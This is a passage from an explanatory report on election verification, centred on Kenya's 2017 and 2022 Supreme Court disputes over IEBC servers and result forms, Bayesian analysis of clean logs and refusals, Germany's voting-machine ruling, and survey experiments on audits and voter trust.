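The judges did not decide whether IEBC was a victim, a culprit or incompetent, and they did not need to, because in every case it could not show that it had verified its total. The inference therefore settled the lawsuit without establishing what had happened on the servers. The majority saw a "systemic institutional problem". They found no evidence of criminal intent by any IEBC member and no misconduct by Kenyatta.

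Odinga had not proved that the breaches changed the outcome, but the majority held that he did not have to. Section 83 of the Elections Act, which dealt with elections that broke the law, mentioned compliance with constitutional principles and the effect on the result, joined by "or". The majority read these as separate grounds, so a petitioner could succeed by proving a serious breach of the principles even if the numbers might be right. Kenya's constitution requires elections to be verifiable, and the majority held that this one was "neither transparent nor verifiable".

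On 1 September 2017 the court annulled the election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days.

### Watermarks that worked against IEBC

The majority found more reasons for doubt in the paper result forms. An IEBC director, Immaculate Kassait, had sworn that they carried security features like those on banknotes, including watermarks, serial numbers and text too small to read without a magnifying glass. The court's registrar then supervised an inspection.

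Of the 291 Forms 34B, 56 had no watermark, 31 had no serial number and five lacked the returning officer's signature. IEBC produced only a certified copy of Form 34C, the document that named the winner, and did not explain where the original was. One of its lawyers argued that the law did not require security features and that IEBC had added them out of an "abundance of caution", but he could not say why only some forms had them.

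The inspectors also examined 4,299 polling-station forms (Forms 34A) from five counties. Only 11, or about 0.3%, lacked a watermark, compared with 19% of the constituency forms. IEBC could have answered much of the doubt about the constituency forms by producing the polling-station forms behind each suspect total.

Other defects are less alarming than they sound. The inspectors found hundreds of carbon copies, but Form 34A was self-carbonating, so filling it in once produced several identical sheets. The judgment is also inconsistent about some counts, describing 269 forms as unsigned in one paragraph and unstamped in another.

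IEBC had told the court how to recognise a genuine form, and 56 of its own forms then failed that test. A missing watermark does not make the numbers on a form wrong, but an operator that applies a security feature unevenly can end up worse off than if it had used plain paper, because every form without the feature looks like a possible forgery.

### The dissents

Two judges would have let the result stand. Ndungu (2017), in *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*, argued that the polling station is the heart of an election. Officials had counted the votes there in front of party agents. Odinga objected to how the results were transmitted, but he had not challenged the counts themselves with evidence that met the required standard. Ndungu asked how a fault in transmission could overturn a decision voters had already made.

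According to Nation's *Forms 34A, 34B were in order*, she also checked all 291 Forms 34B and the disputed Forms 34A herself and found nothing wrong with them. She criticised her colleagues for not testing Odinga's claims against the certified forms that IEBC had filed in court.

Jackton Ojwang, the other dissenter, stressed that Kenya's elections are essentially manual, with modest help from electronics, according to The Standard's *Why Supreme Court Judges Njoki Ndung'u and Jackton Ojwang’ dissented* (2017). On this view, the paper count remained the real count, and a failure in the supporting technology did not affect it.

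This is a strong argument about whether the result was correct. The majority said it had no evidence of faults in the voting or counting at polling stations, and conceded that it could not say how many votes the irregularities had affected. The case produced no rival total, so the annulment was not a finding that Odinga had won or that Kenyatta had lost.

The dissent is weaker on whether outsiders had reason to trust the paper forms. IEBC had held the forms for almost three weeks before the court examined them, and Odinga's lawyers feared that the forms produced in court might not match what the polling stations had sent. The best way to check would have been to compare them with the scanned images and their arrival times, which IEBC did not fully release. Ndungu's check could show that the forms agreed with one another, but not that they were the forms from election night.

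The ruling left unclear whether Chebukati should declare the result from Forms 34A or Forms 34B, so he went back to the court to ask before the new vote (Ojwang 2017, *Raila Amolo Odinga Another Vs IEBC 2 Others*). Nigerian observers are now asking their own commission a similar question about which record should count when two differ.

### An open server and an empty contest

Odinga withdrew from the repeat election and urged his supporters to boycott it. Access to the servers was one of his main reasons. He also objected to IEBC's choice of ballot printer and technology supplier.

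The vote went ahead on 26 October 2017, except in 25 constituencies where violence prevented it. Kenyatta won 7,483,895 of 7,616,217 valid votes, or 98%, according to the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Mwau & 2 others v Independent Electoral & Boundaries Commission* (2017). About half as many people voted as in August.

The day after declaring that result, IEBC let candidates, their agents and observers inspect its results server and logs without a court order. Nation's *IEBC opens its servers to candidates and observers* (2017) noted that only those who had asked for information were given access. Had IEBC done this in August, it might have changed the course of the case. By the end of October the main opponent had left the race, and logs showing no tampering could not resolve objections to the election itself.

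Two activists, Njonjo Mue and Khelef Khalifa, challenged the repeat result and made 20 requests, most of them for access to evidence. In *Mue & another v Chairperson of the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), the Supreme Court of Kenya unanimously allowed them to see the original result forms and a certified copy of the voter register. It rejected 17 of the other requests. Those included requests for access to IEBC's servers, the KIEMS logs, polling-station diaries and internal memos, according to Capital FM's *Dead in the water?* (2017). This time the court did not commission a report on the forms.

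The judges said some requests were impractical in the time left, some lacked detail and some were "fishing expeditions". They had applied broadly the same test in August, when they also refused much of what Odinga wanted. This test is difficult for petitioners because they must say precisely what they suspect before they may see the logs, and the logs are often the only place to find out. The court then upheld Kenyatta's second victory.

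The August ruling therefore attached serious consequences to defying a court order to allow inspection of an election server. This protection is narrower than a general right to inspect, because it depends on judges making such an order.

### 2022: the forms go online

For the election of 9 August 2022, the IEBC put images of the Forms 34A on a public portal where anyone could download them and add up the votes. There were now 46,231 polling stations. The device turned each photographed form into a PDF and sent it to a server, which checked it for security features before publishing it. If a form failed the check, the software dropped it and recorded the anomaly.

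On 15 August Chebukati declared that William Ruto had won with 7,176,141 votes (50.49%) to Odinga's 6,942,930 (48.85%). A Kenyan candidate needs more than half the votes to avoid a run-off, and Ruto had about 70,000 more than half. Moving an average of one or two votes per polling station from Ruto to Odinga would have forced a run-off.

As Chebukati prepared to declare the result, Kenyan television showed him on one side of a split screen and four of IEBC's seven commissioners on a hotel lawn on the other. The four said they would not "own" the result because Chebukati had run the final tally in an "opaque" way.

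Most of the IEBC's leaders contradicted its chairman, so the commission's assurances were now of little use. If the same split had happened in 2017, voters would have had to decide which side to believe, but in 2022 they could add up the forms themselves. The dissenting commissioners objected to how Chebukati had conducted the verification, and a sceptic could reasonably ask them to name the polling stations where the published figures were wrong.

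### How the court tested the 2022 result

Odinga petitioned again, claiming that someone had intercepted about 11,000 forms on their way to the portal, altered them and released them within minutes. The court again ordered supervised access to the server. Kenyans.co.ke reported that Odinga's lawyer, Philip Murgor, complained that the access was too limited and that his team had seen "a large number of deletions". He asked for more time, but the court refused.

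Kenya's Supreme Court dismissed the case on 5 September and gave its reasons three weeks later in *Odinga & 16 others v Ruto & 10 others* (2022). It found that IEBC had complied this time. IEBC had handed over its password policy, the list of user types and their access levels, and diagrams of the system, and it had let the petitioners' agents work throughout the inspection. It withheld only the names of the administrator password holders, for their safety, which the court thought reasonable. The registrar's report found no record of deleted files and no security breach.

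A losing candidate could still dispute the court's finding about the server, because it rested on a short inspection of machines that IEBC ran, and Murgor's team said it had seen something different. The court's reasoning about the alleged interception also has a weakness. The judges said that a forger would need to know the turnout at each station to avoid adding too many votes. That is true for someone who adds votes, but a forger who moved 50 votes from one candidate to the other would leave the turnout unchanged.

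The comparison of forms is much better evidence. The registrar's team took the original paper forms from a sample of polling stations and found that they matched the images on the portal and the certified copies filed in court. Anyone who altered an image in transit would also have had to change the paper original and the carbon copies that party agents took home, or the figures would not have matched.

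Odinga's side did present some forms that differed from those on the portal. Two of his lawyers swore that agents at selected polling stations had given them these copies. But no agent confirmed this, and the forms also differed from the paper originals, so the court rejected them. An independent copy is useful only if someone can testify where it came from.

Another affidavit, by the anti-corruption campaigner John Githongo, relied on a self-confessed hacker who claimed his team had altered the results for president and several county governors. The IEBC did not transmit governors' results electronically in that way. The judges treated the story as hearsay, and Githongo withdrew it.

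The petitioners argued that a commission whose majority had disowned the result could not have run a credible election, but the court upheld Ruto's victory.

### What publication settled

Publishing images of the forms in 2022 largely ended the argument over what they showed. In 2017 the parties disputed the typed figures, the constituency totals and the missing images, and nobody outside IEBC had a full set to compare. In 2022 everyone had the same images, so Odinga had to claim that someone had altered them before they were published. The court could test that claim by opening boxes and checking the paper inside.

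It also meant that a refusal by IEBC would have mattered less in 2022. In 2017 the logs and scanned images were almost the only way to check the transmission, but in 2022 a voter who distrusted the server could learn most of what mattered without it.

Publishing the result forms could not show whether officials had filled them in truthfully, or how many people would have voted if the governors' elections in Mombasa and Kakamega had gone ahead. IEBC had postponed both elections after finding wrong candidate photographs on the ballot papers the day before the vote. Odinga's side regarded both counties as strongholds and argued that the postponement kept his supporters away. The court attributed the postponement to the printing error. The effect on turnout was still a fair question, because the winner had passed the threshold by only 70,000 votes.

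The judges acknowledged that reactions to the result clearly showed that the IEBC had yet to win universal public confidence.

### Trust in IEBC and the 2027 election

Afrobarometer's 2024 and 2025 surveys put trust in the IEBC at 36%. The question was about the institution rather than the count, so the figure doesn't measure what people thought of the 2022 portal. A person can accept that Ruto won and still think poorly of a commission whose members quarrelled on live television.

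Most of the people interviewed were probably judging a body that nobody was leading, because IEBC had no commissioners between January 2023 and July 2025. The new commissioners, under Erastus Ethekon, took office that July, and the next general election will be their first. Odinga, who had contested the last four presidential results, died in October 2025, so the next challenge will have to come from someone else.

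Kenya votes on the second Tuesday of August every fifth year, so the next election is on 10 August 2027. Outsiders will be able to judge some of the preparations well before then, because the rules the court applied in 2017 and 2022 set deadlines. IEBC must have its election technology in place at least 120 days before the vote, by 12 April. It should test it in public about 60 days before the vote, in early June, as it did in 2022.

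IEBC is due to publish the list of network coverage 45 days before the vote, by 26 June. In 2017 Kenyans learned only two days before the vote that a quarter of polling stations were out of range, too late for anyone to check the claim. If IEBC publishes the list on time, parties and journalists can check for a phone signal at the listed stations.

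## Why does evidence from a suspected operator persuade so few people?

A technical guarantee can work as designed and still convince few people. The simplest reason is that the promised evidence does not appear. On election night in 2023, Nigeria's portal showed no presidential forms for several hours.

In other cases the operator holds the evidence but refuses access. In 2017, Kenya's Supreme Court ordered access to the electoral commission's servers. JURIST's *Kenya electoral commission fails to offer opposition server access* (2017) reports that a spokesman for Raila Odinga complained the next day that the commission had offered only printed logs. The commission blamed a logistical error. A printout contains only what somebody decided to print, and a reader can't compare it with the server.

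Evidence can also arrive promptly but fail to address critics' concerns. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2009), examined voting machines that let polling staff compare the number of votes recorded with the number of people who had voted. A match showed that the machine had not lost or added any votes. Critics worried that it might move votes from one party to another, which would leave the total unchanged.

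Some evidence makes sense only to specialists. Most voters could not understand the source code of a results server, even if an election commission published all of it.

Stronger signatures or longer hashes would not have helped in either African dispute, because neither involved broken cryptography. The hacking that Odinga alleged in Kenya would have required a stolen login, and Nigeria's commission traced its failure to a missing folder.

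### How far a clean log should move a doubter

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For example, a voter who thinks there is a 40% chance that officials rigged an election would expect 400 rigged results and 600 honest ones in 1,000 elections like it.

The election commission now publishes a server log with no sign of tampering. Suppose that honest commissions manage this 95% of the time, because equipment occasionally fails. That makes 570 clean logs. A cheating commission controls its own log and can tidy it up, so suppose it manages 80%, which makes another 320. Of the 890 elections with a clean log, 320 are rigged, or 36%. As a formula, where E is the evidence:

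P(rigged | E) = P(E | rigged) × P(rigged) ÷ [P(E | rigged) × P(rigged) + P(E | honest) × P(honest)]

= 0.80 × 0.40 ÷ (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 0.36

The log has moved the voter by four percentage points. Other evidence would move the same voter much further:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the operator is honest | Chance if the result is rigged | Belief in rigging, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
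| A clean log that the operator controls | 0.95 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Official results that match rivals' own copies | 0.95 | 0.10 | 7% |
| A promised log that fails to appear | 0.05 | 0.20 | 73% |

These numbers are illustrative. An honest commission is as likely to produce the clean log as the match with rivals' copies, but the match is far more persuasive because a cheating commission would rarely produce it.

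Some evidence should change nobody's mind. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A voter who believes that a cheating commission could always produce a clean log is therefore right to ignore a clean log. Arguments about logs are often about how likely a cheating commission would be to produce a clean one, so a commission that wants to persuade voters has to show why a cheat would have found the log hard to fake.

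More logs from the same source don't help much either, because an insider who can edit one log can probably edit the others. Even if each log were an independent test, it would take about 13 of them to provide as much evidence as one match with rivals' copies.

The value of a match also depends on what people suspect. The 0.10 in the table assumes that a cheat would alter figures after the count. Voters who suspect ballot-box stuffing would expect rivals' copies of the result forms to match even if the election was rigged. If they put the likelihood of a match in a rigged election at 0.90 instead of 0.10, a match lowers their belief in rigging only from 40% to 39%.

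The same test applies to evidence against the operator. According to the Supreme Court of Kenya, Odinga's side found it suspicious that the running totals in the 2017 election stayed at 54% for Kenyatta and 44% for Odinga. An honest count can also produce steady percentages. A running average over thousands of polling stations settles if stations report in a mixed order and swings if one candidate's strongholds report together. An outsider who didn't know the order in which results arrived could conclude little from the steady percentages.

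People who start with different beliefs will also end with different beliefs. An opposition supporter who is 90% sure of fraud would move to 88% after the clean log and to 49% after the match with rivals' copies. That person can apply the rule correctly, accept strong evidence and still think fraud is about as likely as not.

### When silence counts against the operator

An operator may also decide to publish nothing. Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, that people should then assume the worst.

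Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can stay silent but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples, for example, would have earned more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Sellers can foresee this, so they do best to disclose the true number, even when it is low.

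Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", which leaves the salesman with nothing to gain by hiding anything. In a second version the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. An operator that chooses three server logs out of fifty will likewise choose the cleanest three, and a reader should assume the other 47 look no better.

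Kenya's judges reasoned similarly in 2017. They wrote that if the electoral commission had nothing to hide, it would have opened its logs and servers before any court order.

But the argument needs conditions that often don't hold. In Grossman's model, disclosure costs nothing and buyers can verify what they hear. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can detect withholding. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists three obstacles that other economists have studied: the audience may not know whether the evidence exists, disclosure may be costly, and the audience may be naive. An election commission may never have kept the log that its critics want, or may fear that opening a server would help attackers. Honest commissions then stay silent too, so silence doesn't distinguish them from dishonest ones.

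A commission's refusal to give access is weaker evidence of rigging when honest commissions often refuse too. Suppose a voter believes there is a 40% chance of rigging and that a cheating commission would refuse 90% of the time. If honest commissions refuse only 5% of the time, a voter applying Bayes' rule should raise that 40% to 92% after a refusal. If security worries lead 60% of honest commissions to refuse, the voter should raise it only to 50%.

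Critics can therefore learn more from a refusal when they have made a narrower request. A careful and honest commission might well have refused the unlimited server access that Odinga's lawyers first wanted. The court's narrower order removed most of the innocent reasons for refusing, so the commission's failure to comply counted heavily against it. It also mattered that judges decided which secrets were legitimate, because a dishonest commission would cite security as readily as an honest one.

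People aren't always as suspicious of withheld information as the theory says they should be. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the players receiving it were not suspicious enough of what was missing, unless they got repeated feedback. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) warns that AI companies have a similar opportunity to withhold unfavourable information, because they can choose what to include in "model cards", their published summaries of what a system can do.

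The players in that game had no history with one another. In a bitter election, people who already accept the result may not notice a commission's silence, while the commission's opponents treat it as a confession.

### Why a broken promise costs so much

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, wrote that distrust had become a central problem in risk management. Slovic's research on nuclear energy found that bad news affected people's reported trust much more than good news did. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle: trust is easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

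Some asymmetry would appear even if everyone followed Bayes' rule. In the table, a log that appears as promised lowers the voter's suspicion by four points, and one that fails to appear raises it by 33. The log's appearance has the smaller effect because the voter already thought it was 89% likely.

Even an honest commission therefore gains little by promising a log. It will deliver the log 95 times in 100, but averaged over success and failure, it can expect the voter's suspicion to fall only from 40% to 38%. If it instead invites a comparison with rivals' copies, it can expect suspicion to fall to 11%, although a mismatch would raise it to 92%. So an honest operator should prefer a test that a cheat would probably fail, even though an accidental failure would do more damage.

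Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a general result in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Roughly, when two people start from different beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view. In principle, a commission that believes in its own count and an opponent who believes the count is false should both welcome a better test. But the result requires them to agree on how the test works, and an opponent who thinks the commission will rig the test too has no reason to expect it to help.

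People may also pay more attention to bad news, so Bayes' rule probably doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which the effect of news depended on people's existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. A well-regarded institution may survive a failure that would ruin a suspected one. Few people trusted Nigeria's commission even before 2023. If the upload goes smoothly in January, the commission will only have done what it promised, but another failure would confirm what many already believe.

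### Evidence that ordinary voters can check

Evidence can also settle a question for an expert but be useless to everyone else. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could explain a contribution to ulcer research only by putting the patient through four years of medical school. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but the patient can't verify that. Similarly, an election commission can offer either a simple assurance that nobody can check or a technical record that few people can read.

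Germany's constitutional court dealt with this problem after the 2005 parliamentary election, in which about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of election day. Two voters complained that nobody could see whether a machine had recorded votes correctly.

The government pointed out that the national metrology institute had tested sample machines and that the manufacturer, Nedap, had sealed the program memory. It added that each machine could display two checksums, short codes calculated from its software, for officials to compare with Nedap's documents. One of the complainants replied that the machine's own software calculated the checksums, so a manipulated program could display the expected codes. The interior ministry would not release the institute's test reports because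 Nedap regarded them as company secrets.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had helped examine a closely related Dutch model in 2006. The club told the court that someone with brief training could swap one of the machine's storage media in less than five minutes.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge", which these machines made impossible. It didn't decide whether the machines were secure. Official testing, seals and criminal penalties could not make up for citizens' inability to check the election themselves. The judges wrote that even publishing the source code would contribute little, because only specialists could evaluate it. They thought a checkable election would also benefit honest officials, because it allows "unjustified suspicion" to be refuted.

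The court would still accept some voting machines, such as one that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check before casting it, if officials collect the slips for a possible recount. Voters know which party they chose, so they can spot a false slip without trusting the machine. This answers the ministry's objection that a paper record couldn't cure distrust of a machine because the machine itself prints the paper. Somebody still has to guard the slips and count them honestly, but party agents already know how to watch that work.

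The 2005 result stood. The judges saw no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated one, and thought the effect on parliament could only have been marginal. Like a clean log, the lack of any sign is weak evidence, because a well-manipulated machine with no separate record would have left none. One complainant had made this point, arguing that the machines had removed the means of proving fraud. The court's other, stronger reason was that it had to weigh an uncertain error against the value of keeping an elected parliament in place.

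Kenyan law sets a similar standard. The Elections Act requires election technology to be "simple, accurate, verifiable, secure, accountable and transparent". In 2017 the Supreme Court of Kenya compared an election to school arithmetic, in which pupils have to show how they reached the answer.

Simplicity and security can conflict. The Chaos Computer Club warned the German judges that stronger technical protection makes a system more complex, so even fewer people can examine it. An election commission can reduce this conflict by providing evidence for both specialists and the public. For example, it can digitally sign each image of a result form so that specialists can check it, and give party agents a paper copy that anyone can read.

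### Whose experts would doubters accept?

The German standard may seem too strict, because people often rely on experts, as passengers do when they board aircraft without inspecting the engines. Germany's parliament made a similar argument when it rejected the original complaints, saying that people could presume a technical system works if it has passed a special examination. Even with paper ballots, most voters never watch a count and trust those who do. The court itself accepted postal voting, which the public can't observe, because it allows more people to take part.

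Passengers have little reason to think that an airline would profit from a crash, but critics of an election commission believe that it, or the government behind it, gains from a false result. Even a highly competent expert does little to remove that suspicion if the commission chose and paid them. Doubters may still accept a technical judgement they can't follow if it comes from someone they would have chosen themselves.

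A hostile examiner is more useful to an honest commission than a friendly one. Suppose an opposition party's own expert examines the commission's log. A grudging expert might approve an honest log only half the time, and a rigged one perhaps 5% of the time. Approval would then cut the voter's belief in rigging from 40% to 6%. An objection would raise it only to 56%, because people expected the expert to object anyway.

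This works only if the opposition's experts can choose what to inspect and can publish their findings without the commission's permission. In Kenya in 2017, a court ordered access for both candidates' experts, but they never saw everything the order covered.

Experts may also contradict each other, as Odinga's team and the court's registrar did over the Kenyan server in 2022, and voters must then choose whom to believe. Few voters could have judged that dispute, but anyone could compare the figures on a party agent's carbon copy with those in the image on the portal.

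## Do audits and verification tools change what people believe?

Explaining how officials protect a vote count can raise people's confidence in it, often by a few percentage points and mainly for the place the explanation describes. Whether their side won usually makes a bigger difference. Most of the evidence comes from American survey experiments with paid participants and attention checks. Few of these experiments involved an operator that most participants distrusted.

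### Hearing about an audit

After many American elections, officials recount a small share of the ballots and compare the result with the original count. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compiles these audits for 2020. Yet in late 2022, 55% of Republicans still said that Joe Biden had won only through fraud or that they weren't sure he had won fairly.

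In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans. They told everyone about a presidential election that a Democrat had won. One group heard nothing more. A second group also heard that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two more groups heard this and were told that the audit had found a difference in the vote total, which was 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other.

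Merely hearing about the audit had no detectable effect. The two groups that heard a figure were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but no more confident that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended. What people heard explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers.

Reporting a 1% discrepancy helped about as much as reporting a 0.02% one, although a 1% error could change the winner of a close race. Perhaps any number makes an audit sound more real. The effects are so small that this result could also be due to chance.

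In a second experiment, participants compared pairs of imaginary counties and chose the one whose result they trusted more. Publishing the audit's results mattered most. Confidence rose when officials posted them publicly and fell when they kept them secret. People also preferred an audit of 10% of the ballots to an audit of 1%. The number of miscounted ballots the audit found (0, 10 or 100) made no consistent difference.

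The preference for large samples could be a problem for risk-limiting audits, which check just enough random ballots to make it unlikely that a wrong result goes unnoticed. When the winner has a wide lead, that can be a tiny share of the ballots cast, and a voter who doesn't know the statistics may find such a small sample unconvincing.

Overall, participants had more confidence when an outside contractor did the audit, but while Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues link this to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians had hired outsiders to re-examine the 2020 result. Independence from the election office is therefore not enough to make doubters trust an auditor, because they also ask who hired it. The researchers varied who did the audit rather than how much people trusted that auditor, so party is only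 a rough stand-in for trust. The counties were also imaginary, so participants had no existing suspicions about their officials.

The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes a 2024 experiment with more than 6,000 Americans. Some saw a one-page summary of a real audit, and others saw a page about recycling. The summaries raised confidence in elections in the place that had held the audit, but not in participants' own local, state or national elections. A summary that explained the steps of the audit raised confidence more than one that gave its results.

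Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, showed Florida voters either their own county's audit report or an interactive website with ballot images from Leon County. They concluded that seeing an audit can increase confidence and that the format matters. The website is more like Nigeria's results portal than the report is, because it lets people look at the evidence and not just an official's summary.

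### Explaining the safeguards

Election officials can also describe their precautions before anyone votes. *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-minute video in which Stephen Richer, an election official in Maricopa County, Arizona, explained how the county protects its count. Some of the 4,538 Americans surveyed in October 2024 watched the video, and the rest watched a car advertisement.

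Richer's video raised confidence in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale, roughly equivalent to one viewer in four moving up one point. The effect was the same whether Richer spoke in a television interview or an advertisement. Confidence in state and national elections barely changed.

Maricopa had been at the centre of fraud claims since 2020, so some viewers probably distrusted Richer's office. The effect was similar across parties. However, the sample was national, and most participants had never voted in Maricopa. People with no strong view of a distant county are easier to persuade than local voters who think it cheated them.

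Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, came closer to testing a distrusted operator. Prebunking means giving people accurate information before they encounter a false claim. In February 2023 the researchers surveyed more than 2,900 people in Brazil, a few weeks after supporters of former President Jair Bolsonaro stormed Congress. While in office, Bolsonaro had spent months attacking the voting machines before losing the 2022 election. The machines produce no paper record to recount.

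One group read about the safeguards, in material drawn from the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. Another read mainly statements by Bolsonaro's allies accepting the result, and a third read something unrelated to politics. In the third group, 56.6% were confident in the 2022 election, compared with 63.4% of those who read about the safeguards and 64.2% of those who read the allies' statements.

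Among the third of participants who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro, only 20.0% were confident without either message, compared with 28.2% after the explanation of safeguards and 28.5% after the allies' statements. So information from a distrusted operator can persuade some of its critics, at least for the length of a survey, but about seven in ten still weren't confident after either message.

The explanation did not let anyone check a vote, and a dishonest court could have published much the same text. It should therefore have raised a careful reader's confidence only a little, unless it answered a specific false claim. The extra confidence was still probably justified, since even a report from Brazil's Defence Ministry found no support for Bolsonaro's allegations.

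Carey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with nearly 3,800 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. Some participants read about safeguards, and others read that Republican judges and officials had rejected the fraud claims. Among Republicans, 38.5% of the first group and 43.8% of the second accepted that Biden was the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 32.5% of those who read neither message. People seem to give extra weight to a witness who would have preferred the opposite result, much as they would to a rival party's expert.

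The researchers surveyed the same people again in December and January. By then, most effects of the Republican statements were too small to detect, while the explanation of safeguards still reduced some beliefs about fraud. But many participants had dropped out, and the later estimates did not clearly differ from the first ones, so the effects may not have disappeared.

In January 2023, Carey and colleagues gave about 2,000 of these Americans another explanation of safeguards. Belief in false statements about elections fell from 19.5% to 10.6% overall, and from 41.3% to 19.7% among Republicans. But the share of people who were confident in the 2022 election was 86.8% with or without the explanation. A finer measure did show small gains, and about half of participants had already given the most confident answer possible. Still, people can learn that a particular rumour is false without thinking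 any better of the election as a whole. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* (Carey, Chun and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from Arizona, where debunking specific fraud claims about the 2022 governor's race did not change broader beliefs about election integrity.

Outside a survey, people hear accusations of fraud as well as explanations. Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021) found that unsupported claims of fraud lower confidence in elections. In Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*, the communications scholar Nathan Walter doubted that one message could offset repeated exposure to misinformation.

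The source of a message can also lose credibility. Carey and colleagues took their American text from a website that the federal government has since deleted. The cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky told Scientific American that the federal government no longer counts as a good-faith player in elections. The same text from the same agency might now persuade fewer people who trusted the agency in 2022, and more people who didn't.

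### Text messages from Kenya's commission

The best field evidence about an electoral commission under suspicion comes from Kenya's general election of March 2013, four years before the Supreme Court annulled a presidential result. Kenya had replaced its commission after the violent election of 2007 with the IEBC, which had not yet established a reputation. The IEBC had bought devices to identify voters by fingerprint and a system to publish polling-station results online in real time.

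*Voter Mobilization and Trust in Electoral Institutions* (Marx, Pons and Suri, 2017) describes an experiment in which the IEBC sent 11 million text messages to just under two million voters in the last six days before the vote. The researchers chose the polling stations at random. Some voters received encouragement to vote, some received information about the posts on the ballot, and some received information about the IEBC itself.

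Then the technology failed. European Union observers found that in about half the polling stations they visited, the identification devices did not work or officials did not use them. The transmission system delivered just under half the results, and much later than planned. A programming error multiplied the number of rejected votes by eight.

The messages raised turnout by 0.3 percentage points. But eight months later, people who had received them trusted the IEBC less than people who had not. The difference was larger among supporters of the losing side and in areas where there had been election violence.

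Marx and Suri, in *The Perils of Voter Mobilization*, attribute the backlash to the IEBC's promise of an electronic system that then failed. The longer paper offers a subtler explanation. A commission that can text two million people looks capable, so when its results system breaks down, those people are more inclined to suspect unfairness and less inclined to blame incompetence. Someone who had never heard from the IEBC could more easily assume it was just disorganised.

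It seems unlikely that the messages lowered trust just by bringing reluctant voters to badly run polling stations, because trust fell by as much among regular voters, who would have turned out anyway. The experiment can't show how much the failure itself reduced trust, since people who got the messages and people who didn't lived through the same election. But it suggests that a distrusted operator takes a risk by publicizing its system unless the system works on election day. Nigeria's commission faces that risk in January because it has told citizens they can trust whatever appears on its portal.

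### Winning and losing

Supporters of the losing side tend to trust a count less than the winner's supporters do, a difference political scientists call the winner-loser gap. The States United Democracy Center's *Survey*, published on 2 December 2026, questioned the same 1,222 Americans just before and after November's midterm elections. Among Democrats, whose party won widely, confidence that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 56% to 73%. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

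The voting machines and audit rules did not change between the two interviews. Some of the rise in Democrats' confidence may still have been a response to evidence. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reported in October that most Democrats saw President Trump's attempts to influence elections as a major problem, and many may have been relieved that voting went ahead. But a well-run election should have reassured Republicans too, and their confidence slipped instead.

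The gap was much larger in 2020. Before that election, 61% of Trump's opponents and 56% of his supporters were confident in the national count. Afterwards, 88% of his opponents and 28% of his supporters were confident, so the gap grew from five points to 60.

| What happened | Whose confidence | Before, or without the message | After, or with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump lost in 2020 | Trump's supporters | 56% | 28% |
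| Trump lost in 2020 | Trump's opponents | 61% | 88% |
| Democrats won widely in 2026 | Democrats | 56% | 73% |
| Participants read about Brazil's safeguards | Bolsonaro's supporters | 20% | 28% |
| Participants read about American safeguards in January 2023 | All participants | 87% | 87% |

These figures come from different questions, and the election rows also reflect everything else that happened in those weeks, such as Trump's fraud claims. Even so, the largest effect of a message is less than half the rise among Democrats in 2026 and less than a third of the fall among Trump's supporters in 2020.

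The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections' *Surveying Public Trust in American Elections* found that the wide gap in confidence between Trump's and Kamala Harris's supporters vanished after Trump's clear win in 2024. A year later, confidence had fallen among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and only 60% of the 11,406 eligible voters surveyed expected an accurate national count in 2026.

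If trust rises after an election commission introduces a new safeguard, the commission can't attribute the rise to the safeguard without checking whether trust also rose among people whose candidate lost. If the increase came entirely from the winner's supporters, the safeguard may have had no effect. Surveys taken after Nigeria votes on 16 January will need to record whom people supported.

### How many voters look

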